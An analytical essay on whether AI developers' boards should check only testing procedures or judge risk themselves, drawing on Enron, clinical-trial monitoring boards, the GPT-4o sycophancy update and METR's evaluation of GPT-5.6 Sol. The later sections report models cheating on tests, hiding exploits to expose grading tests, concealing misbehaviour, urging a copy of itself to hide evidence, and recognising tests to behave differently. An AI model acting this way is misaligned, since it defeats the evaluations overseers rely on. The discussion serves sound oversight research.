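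The last argument is about pressure to release a model, which is greatest when the model is finished and a rival is about to launch its own. Schuett notes that pausing would be extremely costly for a developer, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. Whoever wrote a rule months earlier couldn't know which model it would delay, so a board that insists on the rule is harder to sway than one that weighs each case afresh. This is why the process-minded director in the invented example wanted a written rule on combining scores.

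But a rule written in advance works only if the people who can waive it are willing to enforce it. Enron's board waived the company's code of conduct for Fastow's partnerships three times in 1999 and 2000. Directors received the first proposal by fax three days before a special meeting, which lasted an hour and also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. The meeting took place two days before the end of the quarter, and the former head of the audit committee later testified that the company had wanted the deal in place by then.

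A supporter of process oversight could fairly answer that Enron's board failed to defend its own procedure, and that the remedy is a rule that is harder to waive, such as one that requires the company to publish each waiver. That would help when the rule is clear, but not when it doesn't cover the situation or turns out to measure the wrong thing, because then somebody has to decide what to do, again under commercial pressure.

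### How audit committees work

People who think directors should check only the process can cite audit committees as a working model. Every large listed company in the United States has one, and its members oversee accounts that they don't prepare or audit themselves.

The current arrangement dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after the scandals at Enron and other companies. Together with stock exchange rules, the Act requires an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, and it makes companies disclose whether at least one member is a financial expert. The committee has these jobs:

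- It hires the outside auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.
- It hears from the auditor about the company's critical accounting policies, and about other treatments that the auditor has discussed with managers.
- It settles disagreements between managers and the auditor over financial reporting.
- It runs a channel for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees.
- It can hire its own advisers at the company's expense.

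Managers prepare a company's accounts and, every year, assess its internal controls. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify each quarterly and annual report, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. The auditor, an outside accounting firm, gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances under accepted accounting principles. At larger companies, it also gives an opinion on the controls. The Act restricts the consulting that an auditor can sell to a company it audits.

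A safety committee could copy most of this without any director having to calculate a score. It could choose and pay the external reviewers, meet them without managers in the room, receive complaints from testers, and make the chief executive sign each risk report. The committee that the White House Accord describes would have some of these powers.

An audit committee sometimes has to judge the accounts themselves, however. When the auditor thinks a loss belongs in this year's accounts and the finance chief thinks it belongs in next year's, the committee has to choose between them, though it can take advice and will nearly always be wise to side with the auditor. A safety committee would be in the same position if its head of testing and external reviewer disagreed.

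### Do better audit committees mean fewer errors?

Agrawal and Chadha (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, tested the kind of committee that the Act calls for. They searched news databases for American companies that had corrected, or "restated", their published earnings in 2000 or 2001, leaving out technical corrections such as those that follow a change in accounting rules. They matched the 159 companies in their final sample with 159 that had not restated and were of similar size and in the same industries, and collected details of all 318 boards by hand.

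One study found that a company's chance of restating its accounts was not related to the independence of its board or audit committee, or to whether its auditor also sold it other services. But companies were less likely to restate if their board or audit committee included an independent director with a background in accounting or finance. The study describes the difference as large.

There were reasons to think expertise might not help. Audit committees at the time typically met only two or three times a year, perhaps too seldom for even an expert to find anything, and an expert might also make the other members complacent. The results went against both ideas.

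The study has weaknesses. Careful companies may be more likely to appoint financial experts, in which case appointing one reflects their care rather than causing it. The study would also count companies as clean if they misstated their earnings and were never caught. All its data come from before the Act, and Szerwo (2017) points out in *Audit Committee Expertise* that the Act changed both the membership of audit committees and the quality of reporting, so earlier findings may not carry over. *The Accounting Financial Expertise of the Audit Committee Chair and Oversight Effectiveness* concludes that having an accounting expert on the committee isn't enough, and that the chair should be one.

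This evidence weakens the case for having the boards of frontier developers check only the process. Directors' independence, which outsiders can easily confirm, made no measurable difference, while having a director who understood the subject was associated with fewer errors. An audit committee doesn't prepare or audit the accounts, so the expert presumably helped by knowing which questions to ask and recognizing poor answers.

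### Enron's audit committee

On paper, Enron had most of what later reformers would have wanted. The chairman of its audit committee, Robert Jaedicke, was a former dean of Stanford's business school who had taught accounting. Another member was a chartered accountant, and only one of the six members seemed to have limited familiarity with complex accounting. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, reported to the committee regularly and could speak to it without managers present.

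On 7 February 1999 the committee met for about 90 minutes in London. Andersen's partners handed out a single page listing four areas of Enron's accounting, with grades of H, M or L for high, medium or low risk. Every area had at least one H. A lawyer for one of the partners later confirmed that the partners had described some practices as "pushing the limits" or "at the edge". Jaedicke didn't recall hearing that, and said that when the committee asked Andersen how it felt about the transactions, "the usual expression was one of comfort". No director objected or asked for a second opinion. Similar briefings followed once or twice a year until 2001.

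The committee also had to review the dealings with Fastow's partnerships every year. In February 2000 it got a single sheet listing eight transactions, each with a name, a rough value and a description of ten words or fewer. The members spent between 15 and 30 minutes on it with the chief accounting officer. In February 2001 they got two pages listing twelve transactions and spent about as long on them. The largest entry covered four complex deals, "Raptors I, II, III, IV", though directors later insisted that they had known of only three.

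Each transaction was supposed to have its own approval form, usually a few pages long. The members never asked to see one. If they had, they would have found that some forms lacked signatures and that some transactions had no form.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the controls were badly designed as well as badly followed. A diligent director who checked only the process would have pulled a few forms and noticed the missing signatures. That would have been a serious warning, and finding it required no accounting knowledge.

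She would have had much more trouble with the accounting itself. Andersen had recommended the method Enron used for the Raptors, then decided in 2001 that it broke the accounting rules. The correction cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Until then, a director checking whether the auditor approved of the method would have found that it did. Andersen had also relied partly on process when it decided to keep Enron as a client. In February 2001, 14 of its senior partners discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and Enron's aggressive deals, and their reasons for keeping Enron included having the "appropriate people and processes in place".

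Enron's directors blamed the people who had given them information, and one called directing "a part-time job". CNN (2002) reported that John Duncan, a former chairman of the board's executive committee, told senators that the collapse would have happened even "had the board asked more questions". He may be partly right, since the inquiry agreed that managers had sometimes misled the board. But it also found that the directors knew about the high-risk accounting and had approved the partnerships themselves. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist, testified that an auditor's warning of this kind should have led to many questions and perhaps to a third-party review of the accounting. For Sickles, the scandal made "fingers out" indefensible at any company on the verge of disaster. That test is hard to apply, because Enron's directors left their October 2001 meeting thinking that the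 company was still on track, and it was bankrupt within two months.

### Standards, licences and lawsuits

An audit committee can leave a great deal to the auditor because auditors work to shared standards and can be punished for bad audits. Two firms auditing the same accounts should apply the same rules. Governments license accountants, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes-Oxley created, inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine or ban them. Investors can sue over a bad audit. Arthur Andersen went out of business after prosecutors charged it over Enron.

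AI evaluation has little of this. Schuett wrote in 2024 that best practices for assessing frontier risks had not yet emerged. He counts METR as an auditor for his argument, but notes that METR regards itself as a research organisation. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues still described evaluation methods and standards as nascent, and saw little evidence that outside reviewers checked whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. A reviewer that misses a danger may lose its reputation and its next contract, but it generally has no licence that could be revoked.

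When an outside reviewer reports that a developer followed its procedures, the developer wrote most of those procedures itself. The report is still useful, since companies do break their own rules. But a company with weak tests could pass such a review, whereas an accounting firm is supposed to refuse a clean opinion to a company that follows its own bad accounting rules.

Enron is a closer parallel here than the ordinary audit committee, because its business had moved into areas where accounting standards were thin. At a committee meeting in 2001, the corporate secretary noted that the "accounting rules have not kept up w/ the Company's practices". The auditor and the managers supplied their own interpretation, and the directors accepted it. In 2000, a commission on audit committees had already recommended that members discuss with the auditor the quality of a company's accounting principles,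 as well as whether the rules permitted them. Enron's audit committee had a version of that duty in its charter.

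## What is the case for directors judging the risk itself?

Supporters of substantive oversight agree that a developer needs sound testing procedures. But they think somebody still has to judge the risk after staff have followed every step, and that directors should be able to do it. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want company law to require every AI start-up to have a board safety committee. Such a committee could confine itself to checking process, so the proposal leaves open what its members should do with an evaluation result.

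### How much risk is acceptable?

One argument for substantive oversight starts from the limits of any test:

1. An evaluation can show, at best, how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.
2. Whether the benefits justify that risk depends on how much weight one gives to each harm and each benefit, which no test can measure.
3. Somebody therefore makes a value judgement whenever a company releases a risky model.
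4. The board is responsible for how much risk a company takes.

Directors should therefore judge the risk themselves. The fourth premise has good legal support, since Delaware judges treat weighing business risk as the board's job.

The best reply is that directors can make the value judgement in advance. A board could decide once a year how much risk it will accept, write that into the safety framework and leave staff to apply it to each model. Directors would then set the company's values without interpreting a score. This works only if people can describe an acceptable risk precisely enough before they see the results, which medical researchers have been trying to do for decades.

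### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

In a large drug trial, patients may take the drug for years while the results come in. Usually neither they nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. A data and safety monitoring board, a small group of outside experts, sees how many people have fallen ill or died on each treatment. It can recommend that the trial's sponsor, the company or agency responsible for it, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor decides.

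The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, tested whether hormone pills could prevent chronic disease in healthy women after menopause. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) described a trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, of whom 8,506 took the hormones estrogen and progestin and 8,102 took a placebo. The researchers hoped the pills would protect the heart, and they watched for breast cancer as the main possible harm. They planned to run the trial for about eight and a half years.

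The monitoring board compared the two groups every six months. Each comparison is another chance for bad luck to look like a real effect, so the researchers set boundaries in advance. They used a z-score, which compares the difference between the groups with the differences that chance usually produces. A score well below zero was evidence of harm. They required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and less for breast cancer than for seven other outcomes. One of the trial's statisticians told CancerNetwork that they had decided beforehand that even a modest rise in cancer could justify stopping. They had made a value judgement in advance and turned it into a number, as the reply recommends.

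The researchers also agreed on a "global index" of harm and benefit, which counted each woman's first event from a list that included heart disease, stroke, several cancers, hip fractures and death. Counting a broken hip as much as a stroke was another value judgement.

By late 1999, after five comparisons, the board had seen small but consistent signs of harm to the heart and blood vessels, though no disease had crossed its boundary. At the board's direction, the researchers told participants in 2000 and again in 2001 that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots had increased. The trial continued because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

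On 31 May 2002, at the tenth comparison, the z-score for breast cancer was −3.19, past its boundary of −2.32. The global index also pointed towards harm, though less strongly, at −1.62. The board recommended stopping the trial, which had followed participants for an average of 5.2 years.

| Outcome | Change per 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year |
|---|---|
| Heart disease | 7 more |
| Stroke | 8 more |
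| Blood clots in the lungs | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 6 fewer |
| Hip fractures | 5 fewer |

Death rates were almost identical in the two groups, so survival alone gave no reason to stop the trial. On the global index, the hormones caused 19 extra events a year per 10,000 women, or about one per 500. A patient with a deadly disease might accept that risk from a drug that could save her. The investigators concluded that it was too high for healthy women taking a pill to prevent disease.

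So the board couldn't decide from the boundary alone and also had to weigh extra cancers, strokes and clots against fewer fractures and possibly fewer colon cancers. A reviewer who checked only whether any disease had crossed its boundary would have had nothing to tell participants in 2000 or 2001.

A related trial tested estrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy. By the end of 2003 the results had not crossed any stopping boundary, but the same monitoring board was split. Some members wanted the women to stop taking the pills, while others would have let them continue if they received a letter about the risk of stroke. The trial's sponsor, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), stopped the pills in February 2004, according to an NIH statement. Its officials had to choose between two groups of experts who had seen the same data. Directors would face the same kind of choice if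 a developer's specialists disagreed like this over a model.

### What AI testing lacks

Monitoring boards have several advantages that a frontier developer's directors wouldn't. The most important is an agreed endpoint, the outcome that a trial counts. When a central panel rechecked the hormone trial's diagnoses, it agreed with the local doctors on 98 per cent of invasive breast cancers, but on only 82 per cent of specific causes of death. A developer wants to prevent attacks that haven't happened, so it has to count something else, such as test scores.

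Such substitutes can mislead people badly. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a drug meant to improve cholesterol levels, in 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. The drug raised "good" cholesterol by 72 per cent and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25 per cent, but patients on it were 58 per cent more likely to die during the trial. The monitors caught the danger because they were counting deaths. If the company had measured only cholesterol, it would have thought the drug was a great success.

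Monitors can also calculate how often results would cross a boundary by chance alone. Some AI tests have a comparison group too, such as volunteers who attempt a task without the model. But nobody knows how many extra attacks a given score implies, and once a company has released a model worldwide, there is no similar population without it to serve as a comparison.

Sponsors choose the members of data monitoring committees for their expertise. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance, calls for doctors from the relevant specialties and at least one statistician, and suggests considering a medical ethicist when the risks are unusually high. Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong views about the treatment are also usually unsuitable. Frontier AI is a small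 field, so a developer that excluded everyone with strong views about AI risk might struggle to fill a committee.

Speed is another difficulty. The FDA warns that a short trial could end before its monitoring board can act, so the board may have little value unless the sponsor builds in pauses, for example before raising the dose. An AI developer could similarly pause between a limited release and a general one.

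These boards are panels of outside specialists, separate from the sponsor's own directors. The medical example therefore better supports having independent experts judge the risk than having directors do it without them. A developer could appoint such experts as directors or hire them to advise its safety committee. Directors with expert advice would still face the NIH's problem when the experts disagreed.

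### Who gains and who bears the risk

Managers' incentives are another argument for having directors judge the risk themselves. Managers gain money and prestige from a successful release, while most of the people a dangerous model could hurt neither own the developer nor work for it. People tend to underrate a risk when they get the benefit and others bear the harm, so someone other than the managers should judge whether the risk is acceptable. The board is the body inside the company with authority over the managers.

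Medical researchers accepted much of this reasoning in the 1960s. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) traces monitoring boards to a 1967 proposal, which arose from concern that people closely involved in a trial might not be fully objective about its results.

The torcetrapib trial illustrates the pressure involved. According to the medical magazine Patient Care, a Pfizer executive told investors in the last week of November 2006 that the company was preparing to ask the FDA to approve the drug, which could have earned it a billion dollars. On 1 December the monitors found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with an older drug, and 51 among those taking the older drug alone. The trade publication Pink Sheet (2006) reports that the threshold for action was a p-value of 0.01, meaning that if the drug had no effect on deaths, chance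 would produce a difference large enough to reach the threshold in about one in a hundred trials. Pfizer announced the next day that it was ending development. The executive may well have been sincere, because monitors normally keep such comparisons from the sponsor.

An obvious objection is that directors gain from a release too. Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms take board seats at start-ups to protect their investments, and often hold most of the votes that elect the other directors. A director from such a firm may want the release as much as the chief executive does. This seriously weakens the case for directors, because its premises support giving the decision to outsiders, such as a regulator, at least as well as giving it to the board. A developer could partly meet the objection by applying the FDA's conflict-of-interest rules to its safety committee, which would bar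 members from holding shares in the company or its competitors. But members would still owe their legal duties to the company, and few of the people at risk would have any say in choosing them.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

The argument that process oversight can miss a harmful model goes like this:

1. Tests detect only the problems that someone thought to test for, or that happen to affect what the tests measure.
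2. Staff can therefore run every required test, and get good results, on a harmful model.
3. Directors who ask only whether staff ran the tests will then find nothing wrong.

So someone with the power to stop the release has to ask what the results mean and what the tests might have missed.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could harm their mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

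Before the release, OpenAI's review included these checks:

- **Standard test sets** covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Hands-on testing** involved experienced staff talking to the model. Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** could block a release. They dealt mostly with malicious users, and also covered questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
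- **An A/B test** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

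Managers then had to decide whether to act on the good results or on the unease of a few testers. They released the update because users liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and said the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measures. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday staff began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

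The update had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up reward, which was whether users liked the answers. A director who noticed this would have given the test less weight, and to notice it she would have needed only an explanation of how the company had trained the model, not a technical background.

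Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release. It also committed to blocking releases on the basis of testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let volunteers try certain updates early.

Supporters of process oversight can fairly say that OpenAI's new tests filled a gap in its procedures. But its promise about testers' impressions is harder to follow as a procedure, because someone still has to decide whether a comment that the model feels slightly off is serious enough to stop a release. OpenAI also concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything, so there will be other gaps.

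Hindsight makes the decision to release the update look easier than it was. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If they had been uneasy about half of those updates, their warning about this one was much weaker evidence of a problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concluded that the company released the update too early, but it relied mainly on OpenAI's own account and public comments by its staff.

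OpenAI doesn't mention its board in either account. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and expected this one to be fairly subtle, so directors would have had little reason to look at it. The case is good evidence that whoever approves a release should understand the results, but weaker evidence that this person should be a director.

### Can directors use a veto they don't understand?

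Some boards have the power to stop a release, as OpenAI's safety committee does. This power restrains managers only if they believe directors might use it. Directors who can't tell a worrying result from a harmless one won't know when to use it, and managers will soon realize this. So the power is much less useful unless directors can judge the results.

The strongest reply is that directors can act on simple triggers. They could stop any release when staff skip a required test, a score crosses a threshold, or an external reviewer objects. These triggers would have delayed the model in the invented example and would probably catch many careless releases.

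The triggers are weaker against managers who know them and can prepare. A chief executive who expects the board to object only to missing tests will make sure that no test is missing. The triggers also don't cover a case like GPT-4o, where the scores were good and the warning came from testers who couldn't say exactly what was wrong. A director could treat any tester's doubt as a trigger, but she would then stop many harmless updates.

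Directors who stop a release also have to defend the decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. The employees wrote that the directors lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI". Altman was back within five days, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

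That dispute was about trust in a chief executive, so it is only indirect evidence about evaluations. But directors who blocked a popular model could face similar pressure from investors and staff. They might be able to defend the decision for a week or two by citing their reviewer's objection. After that, people would ask whether the reviewer was right, and directors who couldn't answer would struggle to keep blocking the model.

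### Two objections

Critics of substantive oversight worry that it creates false confidence. Directors who have spent days on a risk report may trust their own conclusion too much, and staff and regulators may be less careful because the board has reviewed the report. Enron's audit committee was too easily reassured even though it knew accounting.

Monitoring boards limit false confidence partly by being open about what they don't know. Participants in the hormone trial were told that the balance of risks was uncertain, and the NIH told the public that its experts had split. A safety committee could likewise record that its members disagreed, or that the tests were too weak to support any rating. Process oversight can also create false confidence. OpenAI wrote that it had thought "all the right ingredients" were in place before the GPT-4o update. The objection still has some force, because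 the hormone trial's monitors could calculate how easily chance could have produced their results, and directors reading AI evaluations mostly can't.

The other worry is that directors who study results closely will come to see them as managers do. They would get their data, their explanations and much of their vocabulary from the team that wants to release the model.

The FDA controls contact between a trial's monitoring board and its sponsor. The board agrees a written charter before it sees any results. The sponsor can attend an open session to discuss matters such as recruitment, but the board compares the treatments in a closed session, joined only by the statistician who prepared the figures. The FDA prefers that the statistician be independent of the sponsor, but admits a trade-off, because a statistician also needs to know the trial well to analyse it properly.

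A safety committee could hire its own analyst, give that person the raw results, and form a provisional view before hearing management's recommendation. The separation would never be as complete as in a drug trial, because directors also approve the company's strategy and budget, which may both depend on the release. The chief executive, who often sits on the board, would have to leave the room during the discussion.

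## Can directors judge results while evaluation science is immature?

A safety committee could hire its own analyst, see all the raw results and still not learn how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR tested how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could manage. METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

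### How GPT-5.6 Sol got three scores

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR staff give the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day and record how often it succeeds, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with a horizon of 11 hours might finish an 11-hour task in 20 minutes.

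To find the halfway point, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that starts near 100 per cent for short tasks and falls towards zero for long ones. A simple version is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, P is one half.

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and gets the right answer on three by cheating. With k = 1, its horizon is about 11 hours if the testers count cheating as failure (4 successes in 10), about 21 hours if they discard the cheating attempts (4 in 7), and about 37 hours if they count cheating as success (7 in 10). With a flatter curve, where k = 0.5, the same three choices give about 7, 28 and 87 hours.

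Something similar happened with Sol, on a larger scale. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup.

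| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

11,400 hours is more than five years of work at 40 hours a week. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

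OpenAI's directors could have received any of these sentences in a board paper:

- "GPT-5.6 Sol completes 11-hour software tasks half the time, about level with a model that Anthropic released in February."
- "Leaving out attempts that broke the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol completes 71-hour software tasks half the time, or nearly two weeks' work for a person."
- "GPT-5.6 Sol completes software tasks of more than 270 hours half the time, or nearly seven weeks' work, which is more than the test can reliably measure."

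Management could have defended each statement with METR's data. A director who read the one about 11 hours would probably have moved on to the next item, while the one about 270 hours might have led to an emergency meeting.

The process-minded director in the invented example wanted a written rule for combining scores. METR had a written rule for scoring cheating, and an auditor would have confirmed that 11.3 hours followed from it, but METR still didn't trust the figure. When a model cheats, evaluators can't tell from that attempt whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. For some risks, the cheating itself matters more than the score. A company worried about hacking, for example, should want to know that its model can extract hidden source code from a test environment.

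METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Elicitation therefore involves more than giving a model tools and extra attempts, since changing a few sentences might have produced three different numbers.

Based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, METR still judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but it rests partly on numbers from the company under review. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

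Cheating made Sol unusually hard to score, but METR had trouble with earlier models too. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to set an upper limit on the model's ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

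### Set tasks and real work

Even a precise time horizon might not be a valid measure of how well a model does real work. METR's original tasks had clear answers that a computer could check, but much of the work that matters for safety doesn't. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of people METR timed was too small and biased. METR's researchers had already pointed out that the tasks differ from real ones, for example because they involve no cooperation and mistakes rarely carry a penalty.

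In November METR published results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also wrote in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". For one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

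In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded at 46 per cent of its researchers' real tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They therefore succeeded less than half the time on tasks far shorter than the lowest of METR's three figures for Sol. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated the length of its tasks and METR used different tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

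Directors shouldn't take too much comfort from that. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, from 23 per cent. It also varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. A benchmark that overstates a model's research ability might also be a fairly good guide to its hacking ability, since an attacker, like a benchmark, can check at once whether an attempt worked. Directors need to know which danger management is using a score to assess, because the same score can be valid for one danger and misleading for another.

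### The novices in the laboratory

Biological weapons present a similar problem. Models do very well on written tests about laboratory work, but that doesn't prove they would help an untrained person in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question, with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience.

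The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone on laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

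The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. The difference could easily be chance, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

The AI group did better on other measures. It had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. It also got further through the procedures, with more people than in the other group reaching each step for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

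A board paper could accurately report either that the trial found no significant benefit from AI, or that the best estimate was a 42 per cent improvement and the data couldn't exclude a benefit more than twice as large. The trial was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at the internet group's rate would have meant a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

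The study also had elicitation problems. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might get much more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released more capable ones.

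Even if a much bigger trial showed that the true figure was exactly 1.42, directors would still have to decide whether that amounted to the significant help described in Anthropic's threshold. Hong and colleagues note that experts do not agree on how much help to a novice is meaningful.

### Models that recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to a consensus document on AI risk. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), finds that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, as Sol did, and more often tell a test from real use. The report concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

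Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the report. A model could behave better than usual during a test of its conduct, or hold back during a test of its abilities.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Testers put a model through 1,000 scenarios that tempt it to deceive someone, and it does so in 2, a rate of 0.2 per cent. If it recognised 800 of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in those, its rate in the other 200 was 1 per cent. If it recognised 990, its rate in the other 10 was 20 per cent. Real use probably resembles the scenarios it didn't recognise, but a board paper would give 0.2 per cent however many it recognised.

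Testers would therefore like to know how many scenarios a model recognised as tests. One method is to check whether it mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. On this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5. But other analysis, by Anthropic and by outsiders, suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it, so the better score may not mean that it recognised fewer tests.

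A model's awareness that it is being tested can even make bad results reassuring. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, cheat and conceal misbehaviour. OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Nearly any board would see a chart of falling misbehaviour as good news, but only someone who knew how the company trained and monitored its models could judge whether it was. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release can't settle this, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

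### Thresholds that no score settles

Developers can't avoid these problems by writing better thresholds, at least for now. Anthropic concedes in its safety framework that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Several of its recent decisions have instead rested on comparing new models with its others. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports its tests, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It made a similar argument in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it judged no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model it had already rated as posing very low alignment risk.

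Comparing a new model with an earlier one is a sensible method. Two models that take the same flawed test are probably affected by many of the same flaws, so it is easier to say which is more capable than to say how capable either one is. But if Anthropic was wrong about the earlier model, the mistake carries over to every later model it compares with that one.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number but still requires judgement. Models can cross it by becoming able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They can also cross it through "dramatic acceleration", which requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI progress at twice the earlier rate, and that automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. If models' effective scale, which combines computing power with better methods, normally grew ninefold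 in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold, because doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one.

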